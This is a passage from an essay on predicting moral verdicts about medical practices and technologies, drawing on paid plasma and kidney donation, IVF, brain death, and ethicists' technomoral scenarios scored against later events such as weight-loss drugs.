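These four countries collect the most plasma, and all of them collect enough to supply their own immunoglobulins. This is strong evidence against applying Titmuss's claim about quantity to plasma. It doesn't refute his claim about whole blood, because the paying countries also have more commercial centres and recruit donors more actively.

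Bans on payment have lasted elsewhere partly because countries can import what they don't collect. *The blood feud* estimates that medicines from paid donors' plasma make up about 72% of Spain's supply and 38% of Italy's. Jaworski points out in *America's plasma contribution to the world* that the Spanish company Grifols and the Italian company Kedrion run paid centres in the United States because their own countries forbid them. Spain therefore relies on a practice that its own law forbids. If Americans also stopped paying, Spain would have to find another supply or reconsider its ban, so the two countries' verdicts are not independent.

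### Contaminated blood

In the early 1980s HIV entered the blood supply before anyone had a test for it. Manufacturers pooled plasma from thousands of people to make clotting factors, so one infected donor could contaminate a whole batch. Thousands of people with haemophilia caught HIV or hepatitis C from these products. Much of the plasma came from paid Americans, including prisoners, which seemed to confirm Titmuss's fears. But France relied on unpaid donors, and in 1985 its transfusion service kept distributing clotting products that its managers knew were contaminated.

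Since both systems had failed, the disaster did not clearly favor either side. Governments and manufacturers introduced better screening and treatments that kill viruses. Knowles, who works for the plasma industry's trade association, describes a profound change in regulation since then, but Americans continued to sell plasma. In Europe, trust suffered badly. *In Me We Trust* (Dickenson, 2014) cites a survey in which half of Europeans said they would accept only their own blood or a relative's, not blood from a public bank. Still, most European countries kept unpaid donation.

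Britain had another shock in the late 1990s, when it stopped making medicines from British plasma for fear of spreading the human form of mad cow disease. It imported plasma instead, and in 2002 the government bought an American company that paid its donors. Britons went on giving blood without payment. Opposite arrangements survived similar shocks, so the fact that they lasted is poor evidence that they were originally chosen because of people's values.

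### Kidneys in the United States and Iran

Until the anti-rejection drug cyclosporine became available, most living kidney donors were relatives of the patient. The drug made it practical to buy a stranger's kidney. In 1983 Barry Jacobs, a Virginia doctor who had lost his licence, wrote to American hospitals offering to match patients with people who would sell a kidney. He planned to charge a fee and was willing to recruit poor people from abroad.

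The plan caused outrage. In 1984 Congress passed the National Organ Transplant Act, which made it a crime to exchange an organ for "valuable consideration", meaning anything of value. The act allowed donors to recover costs such as travel and lost wages, and its list of organs did not include blood. Congress might well have banned sales even without Jacobs's plan, because leading transplant surgeons also opposed them. But the plan made a broad ban easy to support, and hardly anyone was then proposing a public system of payment.

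Iran's need was more urgent because dialysis, which filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, was scarce during the war with Iraq. The government paid for some patients to have transplants abroad, and in 1988 it began a programme that let patients without a suitable related donor receive a kidney from a paid stranger. A patients' charity arranges the match. The state covers the surgery and pays the donor a fixed sum, and the patient usually pays more. Iran's parliament did not authorise transplants from brain-dead donors until 2000, after patients and hospitals had relied on paid donors for over a decade.

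American patients had alternatives to paid donors, because the federal government had paid for most dialysis since 1973 and surgeons could already transplant kidneys from people who had died. Iranians may have cared just as much about exploitation but accepted payment because more patients would have died without it. People with the same concerns can reach different verdicts when their options differ.

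### What Americans would accept

Americans' opposition to paying for kidneys could be a fixed moral limit, the kind Roth (2006) compares to a technological constraint in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, tested how much that opposition could change. They surveyed 2,666 Americans who resembled the adult population in age, sex, race and education. After reading about the kidney shortage, each participant compared the present system with one of eight paid alternatives. These differed in the form of payment (cash or benefits such as tax credits), the amount ($30,000 or $100,000) and who paid (a public agency or the patient).

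Participants chose between the two systems at five levels of supply. The lowest was 19,000 transplants a year, roughly the existing number and half of what patients needed. The highest was 38,000, enough for everyone.

| Who pays the donor | Support with no extra transplants | Support if supply meets the whole need |
|---|---|---|
| A public agency | 64% | 77% |
| The patient | 49% | 63% |

Ending the shortage raised support by 13 or 14 points, slightly less than having a public agency pay instead of the patient did. Neither the amount nor the form of the payment made a significant difference. Participants objected to payment by patients mainly because they thought it unfair to other patients, presumably those who could not afford a kidney.

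Participants disagreed strongly, which the averages do not show. Of the participants, 46% favoured payment at every level of supply, 21% always opposed it, and 18% switched from opposition to support as the number of transplants rose. The rest switched the other way or showed no clear pattern. The researchers also offered participants a dollar if they allowed a donation to a foundation that supports compensating donors. Only 21% of those who always opposed payment agreed, compared with 43% of the others, which suggests that many opponents were sincere.

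Jacobs had proposed the less popular arrangement, in which patients pay. If opinion in 1984 resembled these results, people might have responded better had the first proposal been for public payment. The ban also looks a little like lock-in, though a law preserves it rather than a majority. But the survey was done in 2017, and participants had just read about the shortage without hearing a campaign against payment.

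Other information can push opinion the opposite way. For *Markets and Morals* (2015), Elias, Lacetera and Macis surveyed 5,324 Americans online. To hide individual answers, they asked only how many statements on a list each person agreed with. Some lists had an extra statement supporting payment for organs, so the difference in average counts showed how many people agreed with it. Among those who had read nothing beforehand, 68% did. A text about the general benefits of markets had no significant effect, but one about the benefits of legalising prostitution lowered support by 20 percentage points overall, and from 69% to 37% among women.

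The same researchers had earlier found that telling people about the organ shortage increased support. Opinion on paying for kidneys may depend on whether people first connect it with saving patients or with other trades in the human body. These experiments measured only immediate reactions, so they don't show whether those reactions would last through a long debate.

### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

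Under the *End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025), a bill now before Congress, the government, not patients, would pay donors. Anyone who gave a kidney to a stranger would receive a $10,000 tax credit each year for five years. The bill would amend the 1984 act so that the credit did not count as valuable consideration. It has 30 Democratic and 18 Republican sponsors but is still in committee, according to the legislation tracker LegiScan.

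Congress has been more willing to remove the costs of donating. The PKD Foundation (2026), a kidney disease charity, reported that the Senate passed the Living Donor Protection Act by unanimous consent in early December 2026. The act would protect donors' insurance and medical leave. The National Kidney Foundation (2026) welcomed the vote. Elias and colleagues had used the foundation in their donation experiment as an example of a group opposed to payment.

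An earlier bill would have authorised government-run trials of incentives, according to the Cato Institute. Without such trials, Americans can't find out how many more transplants payment would produce, which the 18% who switched sides would need to know. The 1984 ban may therefore help preserve itself, much like the restricted choices in van de Rijt's experiment.

Rules on plasma are changing faster. Jaworski, in *America's Plasma Contribution to the World* (2025), counts more legal changes in the five years since the pandemic than in the previous two decades. The recent changes include the first commercial collection in Ukraine and Uzbekistan.

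### Values, religion and health systems

Religion explains little of this variation. Austria and Italy are both historically Catholic, but only Austria allows payment for plasma. Pakistan is overwhelmingly Muslim, like Iran, but bans organ sales. Health systems explain little more, since France and Germany both rely on compulsory health insurance but have different rules on paying for plasma. A greater tolerance of markets may help explain why Americans allowed a trade in blood, but it can't explain why they ended the trade in whole blood and kept the one in plasma.

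The case for path dependence is therefore fairly strong for plasma and weaker for kidneys. Elias and colleagues note that Iran is the only country that allows payment for organs, and the countries that ban it are otherwise very different. They may share a strong objection to selling organs, but the World Health Organization has also urged governments to prevent such sales since the late 1980s. A forecaster who expected a new country to ban kidney sales would usually have been right. For plasma, the forecaster would have learned more by asking whether companies were already collecting it.

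## First disgust and later acceptance of medical technologies

The American ban on paying for kidneys has lasted for more than forty years, but opposition to some other medical practices has faded much faster. In 1997, soon after scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, the American bioethicist Leon Kass urged people to trust their horror at human cloning. He compared it to their horror at incest or cannibalism, which few people could fully justify by argument but nobody distrusts for that reason. His central claim was that repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it" (quoted on the economics website Econlib, 2009).

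*The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1997) makes a claim about what is right, and Kass did not expect everyone to heed it. He complained that people now had to apologise for opinions that almost everyone had held 25 years earlier, and he quoted Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov, who says that "man gets used to everything". Disgust may fade or last for centuries, whether or not it is wise.

Roth gives examples of repugnance both fading and growing. In 1824 British anatomists could legally dissect only the bodies of executed murderers, and the medical journal The Lancet argued that this rule helped sustain public prejudice against dissection. Parliament expanded the legal supply of bodies in 1832, and exhibitions of partly dissected corpses now attract large crowds. But selling oneself into several years of servitude, once a common way for Europeans to pay for passage to America, is now illegal. In 1998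 Californians voted by 60% to 40% to stop restaurants from serving horse meat.

Roth thinks repugnance is hard to predict because people judge similar practices so differently. For example, international rules forbid paying a woman for a child who is genetically hers, but largely unregulated markets have developed for eggs, sperm and surrogate mothers. First reactions can also be a poor guide to later opinions. A participant in a discussion of transplant ethics told Roth that almost everyone feels repugnance in the first ten seconds after hearing about a market for organs, but that people's opinions diverge as they think more carefully.

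### Choosing cases by the first reaction

To test fairly whether strong early disgust predicts lasting rejection, researchers have to choose their cases before looking at the outcomes, as with moral campaigns. If they start with technologies that people now accept, they can only find disgust that faded. They would therefore need to choose technologies by how people first reacted, and include some that people welcomed.

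The table is a rough attempt at such a test, using options on which pollsters asked similar questions at least twice. The 1978 US figures are from a Gallup poll in the HEW Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a report to the federal health department. The other US figures are from CNN/Time's *America* (1997), Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* and Gallup's 2026 poll. Most of the Australian figures are from Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues' *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (2003), and those on choosing a child's sex are from *High and growing disapproval of sex-selection technology in Australia*.

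| Option | Early reaction | Later reaction |
|---|---|---|
| In vitro fertilisation (IVF), United States | 1978: 60% for, 27% against | 2024: 82% acceptable, 10% wrong |
| IVF for married couples, Australia | 1981: 77% for | 2001: 86% for |
| Donating spare embryos, Australia | 1982: 45% for, 30% against | 1993: 65% for, 30% against |
| Surrogacy, Australia | 1982: 32% for, 44% against | 1993: unpaid, 53% for, 36% against; paid, 30% for, 59% against |
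| Donor sperm for single women, Australia | 1993: 18% for | 2000: 38% for, 54% against |
| Donor sperm for lesbian women, Australia | 1993: 7% for | 2000: 31% for, 59% against |
| IVF to choose a child's sex, Australia | 2007: 6% for, about two-thirds against | 2016: 9% for, about two-thirds against |
| Cloning animals, United States | 1997: 66% a bad idea | 2026: 27% acceptable |
| Cloning humans, United States | 1997: 89% unacceptable | 2026: among the least accepted of 20 behaviours |

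The side that led in the first poll nearly always still led in the last. The lead changed only for unpaid surrogacy, and that may be partly because the 1982 question did not say whether the surrogate would be paid. On this evidence, an early majority predicts the later majority fairly well.

Initial public reaction is a poor guide to how far opinion will move. Choosing a child's sex, cloning humans, and donor sperm for lesbian women all started with almost no support. Opposition to the first two lasted, while support for the third more than quadrupled in seven years. That rise probably had more to do with changing attitudes to gay people than with sperm donation, so a forecaster would have needed to predict those attitudes too.

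Three cases of near-universal rejection are far too few to estimate how often early disgust lasts. The table covers only two countries, and some intervals are short. Pollsters ask about topics in the news, so a technology that people rejected at once and then forgot may never have appeared in a second poll. The polls also measure disapproval, which can come from worries about safety or fairness as easily as from disgust.

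### In vitro fertilisation

People often cite IVF as evidence that fear of a new technology fades. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?* applies this lesson to gene editing. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday, Louise* argues that those who describe a public turnaround on IVF are rewriting history, because most people approved of it from the start.

Hostility to in vitro fertilisation (IVF) came mainly before the first IVF birth and from people in authority. When researchers reported fertilising animal eggs in the laboratory in the 1930s, some commentators accused them of playing God, according to *Use of in vitro fertilization*. Pope Pius XII condemned fertilisation outside the body in 1949. A 1969 Harris poll reportedly found that most Americans thought IVF was against God's will. *Robert Edwards*, a history of the British scientist who developed IVF with the surgeon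 Patrick Steptoe, describes "almost visceral reactions" against it in the scientific and medical establishment. Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund their work in 1971. In the United States, a 1975 order blocked federal money for IVF research without approval from an ethics board, which the government did not set up until 1978, according to Time's *The First Test-Tube Baby*.

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in Oldham, England, on 25 July 1978. Doctors ran more than 60 tests on her in her first days. Her parents had sold their story to a newspaper group, which promised the full sum only if she had no serious abnormality. *A Baby Named Louise* quotes Brown as saying that it is hard to tell what would have happened to IVF if she had been born with a disability. The British press mostly treated her birth as a happy ending for an infertile couple, though *‘Now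 She’s Just an Ordinary Baby’* points out that less friendly reporters had plenty of material, including the father's affair early in the relationship. *Looking into the Test Tube* describes a television documentary that also linked IVF with hope and family life.

A disabled first baby might well have delayed IVF by years, much as the death of Juro Wada's patient delayed heart transplants in Japan. It seems less likely to have ended IVF altogether. An Australian team achieved an IVF pregnancy by 1980, so people would soon have had healthy babies to judge by.

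Gallup interviewed Americans less than two weeks after the birth and found that 93% had heard of it and 60% favoured the procedure, as did 56% of Catholics. Gallup's question included one reason on each side, that IVF was "not natural" and that it let a husband and wife have a child, which may have affected the answers. In the same week, the Harris polling firm surveyed 1,501 American women, of whom 52% approved of IVF and 24% disapproved. While 85% thought it should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children, only 21% would have offered it to unmarried couples and 11% to lesbians or homosexuals. Most (63%) wanted to prohibit it until further tests had shown whether it caused birth defects.

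A forecaster could have learned a good deal from these answers. Many of the women objected to a risk, and evidence from healthy births could remove that objection. Young people were also much more favourable, with 71% support among adults under 30 and 47% among those aged 50 and over. Suppose the forecaster had assumed that later generations would think like the under-30s of 1978. The forecast for 2024 would have been about 71%, which is 11 points below the actual figure. A forecast of no change would have been 22 points too low. (The 2024 question asked about moral acceptability, so the comparison is approximate.)

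Americans have come to accept IVF but remain about as divided over discarding embryos as they were in 1978. That year, 45% of the women in the Harris survey would have let doctors fertilise several eggs and discard all but one, and 40% would not. In 2024, Gallup found that 49% of Americans considered it moral to destroy frozen embryos left over from IVF and 43% considered it wrong.

In Britain, Parliament's early opposition to embryo research was a poor guide to its later decision. In 1985, members of Parliament voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research and allowed doctors to create embryos only to treat a named woman, but the bill ran out of time. Five years later they voted by 364 to 193 to allow research, in an act that also created a fertility regulator, the HFEA.

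Christianity Today's *HEW Ethics Advisory Board* (1979) reported that the new US ethics board had found IVF research ethically acceptable that year. The government let the board lapse the next year and never funded the research. Private clinics went ahead, and the first American IVF baby was born in 1981. In February 2024, Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that embryos were children under state law, and the state's clinics stopped offering IVF for fear of being sued. Within weeks, the legislature passed a law to protect the clinics.

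In Italy, a 2004 law banned donor eggs and sperm and let doctors create no more than three embryos at a time, all of which they had to transfer to the womb. A referendum to relax the law failed in 2005 because only about a quarter of voters took part, after Catholic bishops had urged people to stay at home. Italy's Constitutional Court removed the three-embryo limit in 2009 and the ban on donors in 2014.

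Costa Rica's Supreme Court banned IVF in 2000, ruling that it violated the embryo's right to life. Fifteen babies had been born there through the procedure by then. Infertile couples took the case to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2012 that the ban violated their rights to private and family life. Costa Rica's legislature did not act, so the president legalised IVF by decree in 2015. The Supreme Court struck the decree down, but the Inter-American Court ordered in 2016 that it stay in force. The first baby conceived after the ban was born in 2017. The ban might well have lasted longer without an international court, so its end is weak evidence that Costa Ricans' own values made acceptance inevitable.

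The Catholic Church still opposes IVF, although it long ago dropped its ban on cremation. *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer, 2003) quotes an American bishops' official who said in 1978 that scientists' ability to alter conception did not give them the moral right to do so. The Vatican repeated its objections in 1987 and 2008. Some Protestants have also become more critical recently. Illinois Baptist reported in 2024 that Southern Baptists were considering a resolution critical of IVF, which they later adopted.

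This opposition has had limited influence on the public. Even among Americans who attend religious services weekly, 63% consider IVF morally acceptable. The Progress Educational Trust's *Fertility, Embryo Research and Genome Editing* (2026) reports a survey of 8,688 people in four European countries. Support for state-funded fertility treatment was 64% in Italy and 62% in Spain, both historically Catholic, compared with 57% in the United Kingdom and 54% in the Netherlands. A forecast based on Church doctrine would have put the countries in the opposite order.

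IVF is also now common. According to the HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026), about 21,400 babies were born from it in the United Kingdom in 2024, or 3.2% of all births. The number of patients in female same-sex couples has almost tripled since 2014, to 2,800. In the United States, IVF births have passed 100,000 in a year for the first time.

### Brain death

Brain death also became widely accepted, but with much less public debate. Ventilators had created the option of declaring a patient dead while the heart was still beating.

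In August 1968, three days before Wada's transplant, a Harvard Medical School committee led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher proposed irreversible coma as a criterion for death. Doctors were to check that the patient did not respond to anything, made no attempt to move or breathe, and had no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help confirm the diagnosis. The doctors were to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out sedative drugs and very low body temperature, which can produce similar signs.

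The committee justified its proposal by saying that patients in this condition were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and that the old criteria could cause controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplantation. The committee said little about why someone in this condition should count as dead.

Legal recognition of brain death began in Kansas in 1970 and Finland in 1971. British doctors adopted their own criteria in 1976, without an act of Parliament. In 1981 an American presidential commission backed a model law under which a person is dead after the irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain, and every state eventually recognised brain death in some form. Denmark did not do so until 1990, after its ethics council had advised against it. In 2002 the neurologist Eelco Wijdicks surveyed 80 countries and found that 70 had guidelines for diagnosing brain death, though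 they differed on which tests to use and how many doctors had to agree.

Japan accepted brain death late and only in part. Its 1997 law treated brain-dead patients as dead only if they had agreed in writing to both organ donation and a diagnosis of brain death, and their families did not object. Whether a patient was legally dead could therefore depend on what they had signed. A revision that took effect in 2010 lets families consent when the patient's wishes are unknown. Donation has increased since then, but Japan still has one of the lowest rates of any rich country. A prediction in 1975 that Japan would follow the West would have seemed wrong for more than twenty years before it came true.

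Doctors and lawmakers have converged on brain death more than the public has. In a survey of Ohio residents published in 2004, nearly everyone had heard of brain death, but only about a third knew that a brain-dead person was legally dead. A verdict accepted in law and practice may be less secure than it looks if many people misunderstand it, since a well-publicised case could make them think about it for the first time.

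In 2013, doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath brain-dead after throat surgery. Her family rejected the diagnosis and moved her to New Jersey, where the law lets families refuse a brain-death diagnosis on religious grounds. Her heart continued to beat until 2018. The two states issued her death certificates dated more than four years apart.

Specialists also disagree about brain death. Some patients who meet the usual tests still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that controls hormones, so they have arguably not lost all functions of the entire brain. A national commission on state laws started to revise the American definition in 2021 but paused in 2023 because its members could not agree. The practice has continued regardless. The dispute could end with changes to the tests, changes to the law's wording or more exemptions like New Jersey's. The wide acceptance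 of brain death since 1968 does little to help a forecaster predict which.

### What agreement between countries can show

IVF and the diagnosis of brain death both spread among countries with very different religions and governments. But many countries based their tests for brain death on the Harvard criteria, and fertility doctors learned from the British and Australian teams. Because countries copied one another, their agreement is weaker evidence that the verdicts were predictable than it would be if each had decided independently. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s.

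A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If n countries reach verdicts and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, they provide about as much information as this number of independent countries:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between countries is 0.1, 70 countries are equivalent to about nine independent countries, and if it is 0.5, to about two. Nobody has measured the correlation for either technology, though it is surely higher between neighbours than between distant countries. Even so, 70 similar guidelines clearly provide fewer than 70 independent confirmations.

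However, countries do not always copy one another. Japan passed its brain death law more than 25 years after the first Western ones, and many countries still refuse to allow payment for plasma. When countries with different values all choose to copy the same practice, that is some evidence that it has wide appeal.

The appeal may come from shared benefits more than shared values. In the Harris survey, 28% of American women had either tried for a year without becoming pregnant or heard from a doctor that they would have trouble having a baby. Infertility is common everywhere, so IVF had many potential supporters in every country, whatever people there believed. Recognizing brain death as death let hospitals stop treating patients who could not recover and gave surgeons organs that could save others. A forecaster might therefore have predicted both verdicts fairly well by estimating how many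 people would benefit and how much, without a detailed model of each country's values.

Polls on genetic changes also suggest that the benefit affects approval. In the US Office of Technology Assessment's *America* (1986), 84% of Americans approved of altering human cells to stop children inheriting a usually fatal disease, but only 44% approved of doing so to improve the intelligence children would inherit. Values still matter because people must decide whose benefits and losses count, including whether an embryo's do.

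IVF and brain death may also be well-known examples because countries agreed about them. Countries still disagree about surrogacy, which IVF made widely available. Some American states allow paid surrogacy, Britain allows only payment of expenses, and in 2024 Italy made it a crime for its citizens to use a surrogate even abroad. According to the Progress Educational Trust, support for legal surrogacy averages 68% in the UK and the Netherlands, which permit it, and 43% in Spain and Italy, which do not. The laws may follow public opinion, or people may have grown used to what their law allows.

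IVF for a married couple using their own eggs and sperm has become accepted in countries with very different religions and laws, despite determined opposition and at least one long ban. This is good evidence that acceptance did not depend on one country's politics, but not that IVF would still have been accepted if it had harmed a series of babies. Agreement on brain death is narrower. Most countries with transplant programmes let doctors declare death while the heart is beating, but specialists still disagree about why that is right, and much of the public has never considered it.

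The rules about who may use IVF, and for what, vary much more, but people in several countries have consistently accepted techniques that treat infertility or disease more readily than those that satisfy a preference. In the 1978 Harris survey, 69% of women said they would not want to pick their baby's characteristics. In the 2026 European survey, majorities in every country except Spain opposed letting parents choose a child's sex because of personal preference.

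Embryo editing will test this pattern, which suggests that people will eventually accept editing to prevent severe disease but continue to reject it for choosing traits. The polls so far are mixed. The American poll of 1986 found 84% approval. Thirty years later, when new tools had made such changes look practical, STAT and Harvard (2016) found that Americans largely opposed editing the genes of unborn babies, even to reduce their risk of serious disease. In the 2026 survey, majorities in the UK, the Netherlands and Spain supported editing embryos to help eliminate a severe or life-threatening condition, though none of these countries allows it. The questions differed, so these polls may not show a real reversal, but anyone who had treated the 1986 result as an early verdict would have been surprised by the 2016 one.

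## How ethicists try to foresee moral controversy over technology

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody yet knows what effects it will have. Once the effects are clear, companies have invested in it and people have arranged their lives around it, so changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is known as *Collingridge's dilemma*. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

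Collingridge had little faith in forecasts and preferred technologies that people could easily change later. Other scholars, many of them Dutch, have tried to predict what people will argue about.

The dilemma affects moral judgment too. Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink (2009), in *Exploring Techno-Moral Change*, point out that people who live with a technology tend to take it for granted, along with the rights and duties that came with it. People who judge it beforehand are freer to consider alternatives, but they know less about it. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, adds that a new technology can unsettle the norms people need to judge it.

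Someone can foresee which arguments people will make without foreseeing which will win. In 1874, the Spectator's writer on cremation foresaw the worry about poisoning but not the acceptance of cremation.

### Working forward from the technology

Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, proposes a method that he calls *anticipatory technology ethics*. It examines a technology at three levels:

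1. The technology itself. Ethicists ask engineers how it works and which features nobody could design out. For example, people knew early on that nuclear power would produce radioactive waste, whatever form it took.
2. The devices and procedures that may come from it. Ethicists read existing forecasts and consult engineers, historians and marketing experts. They can even take ideas from science fiction, provided that someone checks whether the ideas are plausible.
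3. The ways people may use each device or procedure. Ethicists vary the user, the place and the purpose. One of Brey's examples is using IVF to help older women become pregnant, which raises questions that IVF in general does not.

At each level, ethicists look for possible harms, violations of rights, effects on well-being and unfair distributions. Findings about the technology itself are the most reliable, because they don't depend on guesses about what people will do with it. But many disputes are about particular uses, such as who may have IVF.

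Brey wants to find the issues that deserve attention, and does not claim to foresee the arguments or which side will win. He thinks public debate is a poor guide to these issues because people may overlook a serious problem when the technology is hard to understand, or argue fiercely over a misunderstanding. This approach is sensible for someone advising engineers, but someone forecasting verdicts has to take mistaken arguments seriously, such as the Victorian one about bad air from corpses.

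### Arguments that come up every time

In 2007 Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip catalogued the arguments that recur whenever a technology is new. As Swierstra and colleagues summarise the catalogue, a debate typically opens with a promise, which sceptics question in four ways:

- Will it work?
- Will the side effects outweigh the benefits?
- Is there a better way to get the same benefit?
- Is the supposed benefit really a good thing?

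Opponents often then appeal to a right or a duty. Supporters can reply that the principle is wrong, that it doesn't apply, that it favours their own side or that another principle matters more. Disputes about fairness usually concern whether the benefits will reach poor people without political help. In arguments about the good life, some people celebrate overcoming human limits and others warn against playing God.

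Finally, people argue about technology in general. Supporters say the new practice is much like an old one that everybody accepts, or that people will get used to it. Opponents say it is the start of a slippery slope.

The catalogue fits the cremation debate of 1874 fairly well, since that debate included a promise of better health, a feared side effect (poisoning) and a bishop's warning of a slippery slope to social revolution. Ethicists have also used it to sort the arguments about nanotechnology and tissue engineering. But the categories are so broad that almost any argument would fit somewhere, so a good fit is only weak evidence of foresight. The catalogue also does not indicate which side will win, and Swierstra and Rip did not design it to.

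### Scenarios in which morality changes too

People may judge a technology by values that the technology itself helped change. Swierstra and colleagues give the example of the contraceptive pill. Western societies already valued autonomy, and the pill made it easier for women to claim it in their sexual lives and harder for others to object. In a strongly patriarchal society, the same pill could have made women's position worse.

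*Technomoral scenarios* are stories about the future in which technology and morality change each other in turn. The writer first describes what people currently believe and do about the matter, then introduces the technology and uses the catalogue to imagine the promises, objections and replies. Last, the writer imagines how the dispute ends. People might change the technology to suit their morals, change their morals to suit the technology, or do some of each. *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality*, by Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding, contains a scenario of this kind about medical nanotechnology and the rules for experiments on people. According to Brey, it is set in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030.

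Only the last step concerns who wins the controversy, and Swierstra and colleagues admit they are "on very thin ice" there. They offer two guidelines for choosing a plausible ending. The first is that abstract principles that have survived in many settings, such as not harming others, will probably outlast specific rules, such as those on whether doctors need a ten-year-old's consent. The second is that a technology strengthens the norms it makes easier to follow and weakens those it makes harder to follow.

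The first rule has exceptions, as they acknowledge. The belief that homosexuality was perverse lasted for centuries, then lost much of its force within a few decades. A bigger difficulty is that both sides can usually claim the same durable principle. In the obesity pill scenario, supporters say that autonomy means letting people buy the pill, while opponents say that it means controlling oneself without one. Knowing that autonomy will still matter in thirty years doesn't help a forecaster predict which view will prevail.

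Ethicists claim more foresight for these scenarios in some texts than in others. A research project described in 4TU.Ethics' *Developing scenarios of moral controversies concerning new biomedical technologies* set out to test whether its framework could "plausibly predict future moral controversies". This aim covers disputes but not how they end. In 2009 Swierstra and colleagues wrote that nobody can predict the future and that they wanted to stimulate people's moral imagination. At most, then, ethicists claim to foresee the arguments, and they offer the endings as material for discussion.

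### The obesity pill and the drugs that arrived

The 2009 scenario imagines a pill that lets people eat as much as they like without gaining weight. It begins in the Netherlands, where some people blame obesity on weak will, while others blame an unhealthy environment and want the government to change it. The first group objects that the pill turns a healthy body into something people buy rather than earn. The second objects that it treats a social problem with a drug and that the people who most need it can't afford it.

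In the ending, doctors first give the pill to a small group of severely obese patients. Others buy it online or persuade their doctors to prescribe it, and people start to see obesity as a disease instead of a sin. Many come to see exercise as a waste of time and question the need to regulate food companies. Swierstra and colleagues call this "the liberation of fun".

Effective weight-loss drugs arrived about a decade later. Semaglutide went on sale as the diabetes treatment Ozempic, and American regulators approved a weight-loss version, Wegovy, in June 2021. *Pills pills pills*, a commentary by the think tank FreedomLab, describes how weight loss went from a side effect to a goal in itself. Rahel Koch, interviewed in KHMW's *Reframing of Ozempic fails to recognize the value of diverse human bodies*, describes an extremely polarised debate, with celebration on one side and moral outrage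 on the other.

The table compares the main predictions with events so far. The scoring is a rough judgment.

| Prediction in the scenario | Type | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Critics call the drug a technical fix for a social problem. | Argument | Right. FreedomLab calls it a "techno-fix". |
| Critics say that losing weight this way takes no willpower. | Argument | Right. Users often hear that they took the easy way out. |
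| People argue about whether poorer patients will get it. | Argument | Right. Price and insurance cover have been major issues. |
| Use spreads from patients to people who simply want to be slimmer. | Outcome | Right, though the first patients had diabetes. |
| People stop treating obesity as a moral failing. | Outcome | Wrong so far. Koch says people may still be judged for it. |
| People eat for pleasure without guilt and lose interest in exercise. | Outcome | Wrong so far. The drugs reduce appetite, and doctors still recommend exercise. |
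| Support for regulating the food industry weakens. | Outcome | No clear sign. Britain restricted advertising of unhealthy food in January 2026. |

The scenario predicted the arguments well but the outcomes poorly. Its success with the arguments is less impressive because slimming drugs had been on sale for decades by 2009, and critics had already made most of these points about earlier drugs. In the scenario, calling fatness a disease frees people from blame. It omits an argument Koch reports, that the label can make the stigma worse by implying that fat bodies need a cure.

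The poor result on outcomes is partly due to a wrong guess about how the drug would work. A pill that let people eat anything might have led to guilt-free feasting, but semaglutide works largely by making people want less food. A forecaster can reason well about morality and still be wrong because the technology turns out differently than expected. Wegovy was also approved only five years ago, and some of the predicted changes could still come.

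Some of the disputes are still open. Brown, Devolder and colleagues have studied moral attitudes to Ozempic, including the role of effort and praise. Maastricht University's *Ozempic* notes that insurance coverage for the drugs seems odd if obesity is a personal failing, but calls that view of obesity deeply flawed. It also gives a purely financial argument for coverage, since a survey by the university's researchers put the total cost of obesity at about €10,000 per person a year.

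### Mapping the values people might come to hold

Danaher's axiological futurism starts from values instead of from a particular technology. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, explains that Danaher divides a moral system into four parts: what counts as good or bad, who matters morally, how the values rank against one another, and how a society should distribute what is good. Changing one part at a time produces a map of the moralities people could come to hold. The map soon becomes very large, because six values can be ranked in 720 ways and each ranking can be combined with different views about who matters morally.

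Hopster proposes limiting the map to *realistic possibilities*. A change in values is realistic if present knowledge doesn't rule it out and there is some reason to think it could happen, such as a known mechanism or a historical precedent. This excludes Danaher's example of a society that values only the pleasure of scratching one's knees. Hopster also thinks the map should allow for new values to appear and old ones to disappear. Sustainability became a widely shared value only in the late twentieth century. Being born outside marriage was once a grave moral matter in England but now has almost no moral significance there.

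For practical purposes, Hopster would concentrate on the realistic changes in values that would do the most harm, even if they are unlikely. He compares this to planning for a collapse of Atlantic ocean currents, which would be disastrous, though climate scientists have considered it very unlikely this century. He thinks it may be futile to try to work out which changes are most likely.

Danaher is somewhat more hopeful. In *The Mechanics of Moral Change*, he suggests that some simple, predictable forces shape people's morals, including concern for their reputation within a group. But neither philosopher claims to predict which side will win a particular dispute, and a set of realistic possibilities becomes a forecast only if someone assigns probabilities to them. Hopster asks whether growing moral disagreement is a sign that values are about to change. An answer could help with prediction,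 but he notes that the theory on this is still undeveloped.

### Scoring the scenarios

Nobody seems to have systematically checked these exercises against what later happened, even in 2025 or 2026, when the dates of several imagined futures were close or had already passed. Researchers do study past cases, but usually for reasons other than checking forecasts. In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel examine the pregnancy test, the contraceptive pill and brain death to explain why new technologies disrupt morality.

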